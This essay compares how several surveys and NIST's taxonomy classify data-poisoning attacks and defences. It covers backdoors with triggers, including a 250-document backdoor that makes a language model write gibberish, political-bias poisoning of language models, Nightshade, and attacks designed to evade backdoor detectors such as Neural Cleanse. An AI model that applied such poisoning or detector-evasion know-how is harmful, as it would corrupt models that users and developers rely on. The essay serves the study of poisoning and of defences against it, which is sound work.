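Carlini's figure of some 6,000 papers covers every kind of attack on machine learning. Reviews of data poisoning cover far fewer, and their authors have to decide which differences between attacks matter most. Cinà and colleagues first classify attacks by what the attacker wants. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) first classifies them by whether the attacker needs access to the finished model's inputs. The choice determines which attacks are grouped together and can leave some outside every group.

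### One attack in eleven columns

Cinà and colleagues sort about 45 attacks from computer vision into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning, and describe each attack in a table. Gradient matching, for example, is a targeted attack that alters correctly labelled training images to change the prediction for one chosen input.

The first two columns give the attacker's goal, which for gradient matching is to have specific inputs misclassified as a class the attacker chooses. Three columns cover what the attacker knows about the training data, the model and the test inputs. Gradient matching requires knowing the target input in advance. The next three cover the attacker's means: the training setting, whether the poison keeps its correct labels, and how much of the training set it makes up. In gradient matching, the model is trained from scratch and the poison keeps its correct labels.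 Two more columns give the method of altering the training data, which is "bilevel" for gradient matching, and the change to test inputs, which gradient matching leaves unaltered. The last column marks attacks on deep neural networks.

BadNets, the backdoor attack that used stickers on traffic signs, has the same two entries for its goal. Only the column for changes to test inputs shows that BadNets works on any photograph with a sticker, while the other attack works on a single photograph.

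The column for the amount of poison has only three values: up to 10% of the training set, up to 30%, and more than 30%. BadNets poisoned 10% of a training set of handwritten digits. The 250 documents that made a language model write gibberish after a trigger were about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Both amounts count as "small", although the first share is more than 60,000 times the second.

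The survey also fits all three classes into one formula:

> choose the poison to maximise α · L(V, θ\*) − β · L(V_t, θ\*)
>
> where θ\* is the result of training on the clean and poisoned data together

V again contains clean inputs with their correct labels, and V_t now stands for any inputs the attacker wants misclassified, with the attacker's labels. With α = 1 and β = 0, the attacker seeks general failure. With α = −1 and β = 1, the attacker keeps the model accurate on V and teaches it the chosen answers on V_t, which is a targeted attack. A backdoor uses the same two values but adds the trigger to every input in V_t. (For these two attacks the survey gives β as −1. That looks like a slip, because it contradicts the survey's separate formula for targeted attacks, in which the attacker minimises both losses.)

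### Attacks without a class of their own

V_t can be a single photograph or a sample from one group of people. In the second case, the formula describes a subpopulation attack. None of the three classes is specifically for such attacks, so Cinà and colleagues list the one by Jagielski and colleagues under targeted poisoning, though they point out that its goal is more ambitious than that of an attack on a fixed list of inputs. Goldblum and colleagues mention attacks on particular demographic groups only as a largely unexplored goal for future work.

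The attack on a single legitimate email that Barreno and colleagues described in 2010 doesn't fit either, because it violated availability, whereas Cinà and colleagues match targeted poisoning with integrity. This mismatch may be why their survey dates the first targeted attacks to 2017. It can't be the whole explanation, because Goldblum and colleagues don't organise attacks by violation and also credit a 2017 paper with the first study of targeted poisoning.

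Attacks on privacy, such as *Truth Serum*, are missing simply because Cinà and colleagues knew of none in 2022. Yet *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a later survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), also leaves out privacy, listing only performance, robustness and fairness as possible impacts.

### Which defences researchers have tested against which attacks

Cinà and colleagues also sort more than 70 defences into six families:

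- removing suspicious examples from the training data
- training in a way that limits the influence of any one example
- checking whether a finished model contains a backdoor
- repairing a poisoned model
- reconstructing the trigger
- cleaning the inputs that the finished model receives

A second table matches these families of defences with the methods of attack. Each cell lists the papers that tested the combination, or marks it as untested or impossible. For instance, defences that reconstruct a trigger can't work against an indiscriminate attack, which has no trigger. Cleaning the trained model's inputs doesn't help either, because the attacker hasn't altered them.

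Defences have been tested very unevenly across types of attack. The survey lists around 50 defences tested against backdoors whose trigger is a patch, but only 11 tested against triggers that change an image's content naturally, such as sunglasses or a smile. Only about one defence in six was tested against more than one kind of trigger. The survey lists none tested against indiscriminate attacks that solve the bilevel problem with correctly labelled images, the approach behind some unlearnable data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later proposed orthogonal projection as a defence against unlearnable data.

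A full cell shows only that researchers have run tests, whether or not the defence worked. The survey lists three attacks designed to get past particular backdoor defences, and all three defeated Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small pattern that can change a model's answer on many inputs. Cinà and colleagues note that such attacks tend to break the same few defences. The other defences may look stronger only because nobody has designed an attack to get past them.

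The table has no row for group attacks, so a reader can't tell from it whether anyone has tested a defence against them.

### Sorting by access, then by technique

Goldblum and colleagues divide attacks into those that need only the training data and those that also need access to test inputs, which are the backdoors. They sort the training-only attacks mainly by technique, including feature collision, bilevel optimisation, label flipping and influence functions, and have no headings for breadth. Their section on bilevel optimisation therefore contains both gradient matching against a single photograph and a later method that uses the same objective to make a whole dataset unlearnable. These two attacks are at opposite ends of the range of breadth, but grouping them makes it easy to see that the second grew out of the first.

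The reviews differ on how realistic the second method is. Cinà and colleagues object that it requires control of almost the entire training set, which few attackers could obtain. Goldblum and colleagues present it as a way to release a dataset safely, for example when a social media company wants to stop competitors from training on its users' images. The company already holds all of those images, so an assumption that would be extreme for an outsider is ordinary in its case, but neither scheme records who the attacker is.

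Categories of technique also overlap. Cinà and colleagues class Koh and Liang's attack, which estimates how altering a training image would affect one prediction, as bilevel. Zhao and colleagues class it as influence-based, and Goldblum and colleagues discuss it under both headings. All three choices are defensible, because the hard part of the bilevel problem is estimating how the victim's training will respond to the poison, and the influence calculation is one way to do that.

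All three reviews call gradient matching a bilevel method, though the term fits the problem it addresses better than the procedure it uses. Goldblum and colleagues explain that bilevel methods simulate the victim's training and optimise the poison through that simulation, which gradient matching skips.

### Seven characteristics and six families of algorithm

Zhao and colleagues keep the description of an attack apart from the method of making the poison. They describe attacks by seven characteristics:

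| Characteristic | Options |
|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Labels, inputs, or both |
| Goal | Untargeted, targeted or backdoor |
| Knowledge | White-box, grey-box or black-box |
| Stealthiness | Stealthy or non-stealthy |
| Scope | One input, inputs that share a pattern, one class, or many classes |
| Impact | Performance, robustness or fairness |
| Variability | Static or dynamic |

The six families of algorithm are simple rules of thumb (such as adding a patch), label flipping, feature collision, bilevel optimisation, influence functions and generative models that produce the poison.

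Listing scope separately creates a category for an attack that makes a classifier fail on every stop sign but not on other classes. There is still no category for attacks on groups that aren't classes, and Zhao and colleagues, too, classify the subpopulation attack as targeted poisoning.

The survey's three options for impact (performance, robustness and fairness) fit narrow attacks badly. "Performance" covers attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy through widespread misclassification. The survey's examples include gradient matching and *MetaPoison*, but researchers designed both to change the prediction for a chosen input while leaving overall accuracy intact. One wrong prediction doesn't clearly affect robustness or fairness either.

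The label "fairness" identifies attacks meant to make a model's errors fall unevenly, a purpose that the other reviews' terms leave out. An attack by Solans and colleagues increases the disparities in how a model treats different demographic groups. Goldblum and colleagues use it as an example of an untargeted attack, and Cinà and colleagues count it as indiscriminate.

The survey uses "dynamic" for two different kinds of attack. One of its examples is a trigger that looks different on every input, which does not require the attacker to keep poisoning. Another is an attack on recommendation systems in which the attacker must keep poisoning, adjusting the poison in response to the system's behaviour.

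### Concepts as triggers and targets

Instead of sorting attacks on language models into classes, Fendley and colleagues describe each one by four specifications:

- The poison set is the data the attacker wants to use, in both training and testing.
- The trigger function is the change the attacker makes to those inputs.
- The poison behaviour is the change the attacker wants in the output.
- The deployment covers whether the attacker alters only the data or the training procedure too, and whether the trigger changes anything.

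An attacker can define each of the first three concretely or by a concept. A poison set might contain every text that mentions a certain name, which is concrete, or every text about politics, which is conceptual. A concrete trigger inserts fixed characters such as "cf", while a conceptual one might rewrite the sentence with unusual syntax. Fendley and colleagues use a "meta-function" for concepts, which tests whether a text has the required property. In one study they review, 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to give a language model a political bias that extended beyond the training examples.

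At deployment, attacks on unaltered inputs use the identity trigger, a trigger function T with T(x) = x. The attacker may use a different trigger to alter the training data. In gradient matching, for example, the attacker changes the training images but not the target. The paper's formal definitions don't fully allow for this, because they use the same T for training and test data.

Combining a conceptual poison set with an identity trigger directly describes a group attack, without an extra class. The meta-function selects the group, as Jagielski and colleagues' filter function does, and the attacker leaves the group's members unaltered.

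Fendley and colleagues measure attacks by six metrics: success rate, performance on clean data, efficiency, persistence, whether the labels are correct, and stealthiness. (The paper later counts seven, because it treats the stealthiness of the data and of the model separately.) The success rate is an average:

> attack success rate = the average of F(correct answer, model's answer) over the poisoned test inputs

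F equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, but can also fall in between, for instance to show how insulting an output is. Persistence is the same average measured after further training or a defence.

When any wrong answer counts as a success and the trigger leaves the input unchanged, the success rate includes mistakes that the clean model would have made anyway. For example, a group that the clean model gets wrong 30% of the time would show a 30% success rate before any poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues subtract these mistakes when they measure target damage.

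Fendley and colleagues want to replace the usual yes-or-no judgement of whether labels are correct with a count, which they call human label disagreement. As they define it, however, the count goes up when a person would assign the same label as the attacker, so it measures agreement.

Their distinction between efficiency and stealthiness is more useful, because researchers have called attacks "stealthy" both when the poison is hard to detect and when there is little of it. The attack with 250 documents was efficient, but its poison was not hard to detect, since each document contained several hundred random tokens.

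The scheme also helped them identify deletion as a neglected type of attack. Nearly all the attacks they reviewed insert or replace something. Developers already remove harmful text from their training data, which changes what a model learns much as a deletion attack would, though without hostile intent.

### How the reviewers chose their papers

Of these four reviews, only the one by Fendley and colleagues sets out its search terms and selection criteria. They searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for work published since 2018 in computer science and linguistics. According to the appendix, the title or abstract had to contain at least one word from each of three lists, one on poisoning, one on language models and one on training (the main text says the abstract or introduction). The researchers then screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, excluded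 attacks on models that were already trained, and recorded 34 traits of each of the 65 remaining papers. They don't report how many papers the search returned, so readers can't tell how many they rejected.

The introductions to the other three reviews give no search terms or criteria for inclusion. Zhao and colleagues write that they review "representative studies". All three reviews are better read as expert surveys, which rely on their authors' knowledge of the field. An expert survey can include an important paper that a keyword search would miss, but counts based on its selection are harder to interpret. The gap between 50 defences against patches and 11 against more natural triggers may partly reflect which papers Cinà and colleagues knew or considered important.

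A documented search makes counts easier to interpret. Of the 65 papers on language models, 35 examine whether the poison survives defences and 15 deal with correctly labelled poison. But a search can miss relevant work. Fendley and colleagues include attacks on image generators, yet their bibliography doesn't list Nightshade, the best-known tool for such attacks, which appeared in 2023. Their keywords wouldn't match a paper on image generators that doesn't mention language models in its title or abstract.

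Neither approach prevents overlap. Zhao and colleagues and Fendley and colleagues each describe their 2025 review as, to their knowledge, the first of its kind on poisoning language models. Zhao and colleagues also compare their survey with 12 earlier ones in a table based on their own categories, and only theirs has a tick for every characteristic and family of algorithm. Goldblum and colleagues get no tick for covering attackers' goals, although they distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks.

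### Three attacks under five schemes

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, first divides attacks by the kind of model. For predictive models, such as classifiers, it distinguishes availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. For generative models, it classes the poisoning of training data as a supply-chain attack.

The table classifies three attacks under each of the five schemes: gradient matching, Nightshade (which makes an image generator draw the wrong subject), and the 250-document backdoor. The first three reviews discuss gradient matching. The other placements follow from each scheme's definitions.

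| Scheme | Gradient matching | Nightshade | 250-document backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinà and colleagues | Targeted; bilevel | Targeted, for lack of a class for groups; feature collision | Backdoor; an integrity violation |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Training only; bilevel | Training only; feature collision | Training and testing; basic backdoor |
| Zhao and colleagues | Scope of one input; bilevel | Scope of one class or of one shared pattern; feature collision | Scope of one shared pattern; rule of thumb |
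| Fendley and colleagues | Identity trigger at test time; chosen class | Identity trigger at test time; conceptual behaviour | Concrete trigger; conceptual behaviour |
| NIST | Targeted poisoning of a predictive model | Supply-chain attack on a generative model | Supply-chain attack on a generative model |

Nightshade is the hardest attack to classify. Every affected prompt mentions dogs, so the word "dog" resembles a trigger, but users type it themselves and the attacker never touches a prompt. Goldblum and colleagues first sort attacks by whether the attacker needs access to test inputs, and by that criterion Nightshade is not a trigger attack.

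In Cinà and colleagues' scheme, the 250-document backdoor is an integrity violation, although it makes the model produce gibberish, which damages availability. NIST's scheme puts the same attack under the same heading as Nightshade, although only the backdoor requires the attacker to place a trigger in the model's input.

None of these schemes has a category for the main finding about the 250 documents, that the number needed stayed nearly constant as the training data grew. Fendley and colleagues come closest. They informally define efficiency by the amount of data the attacker must poison, but their formula uses the poisoned share of the data. By that measure, the attack on the largest model looks about 22 times as efficient as the attack on the smallest, even though both used 250 poisoned documents.
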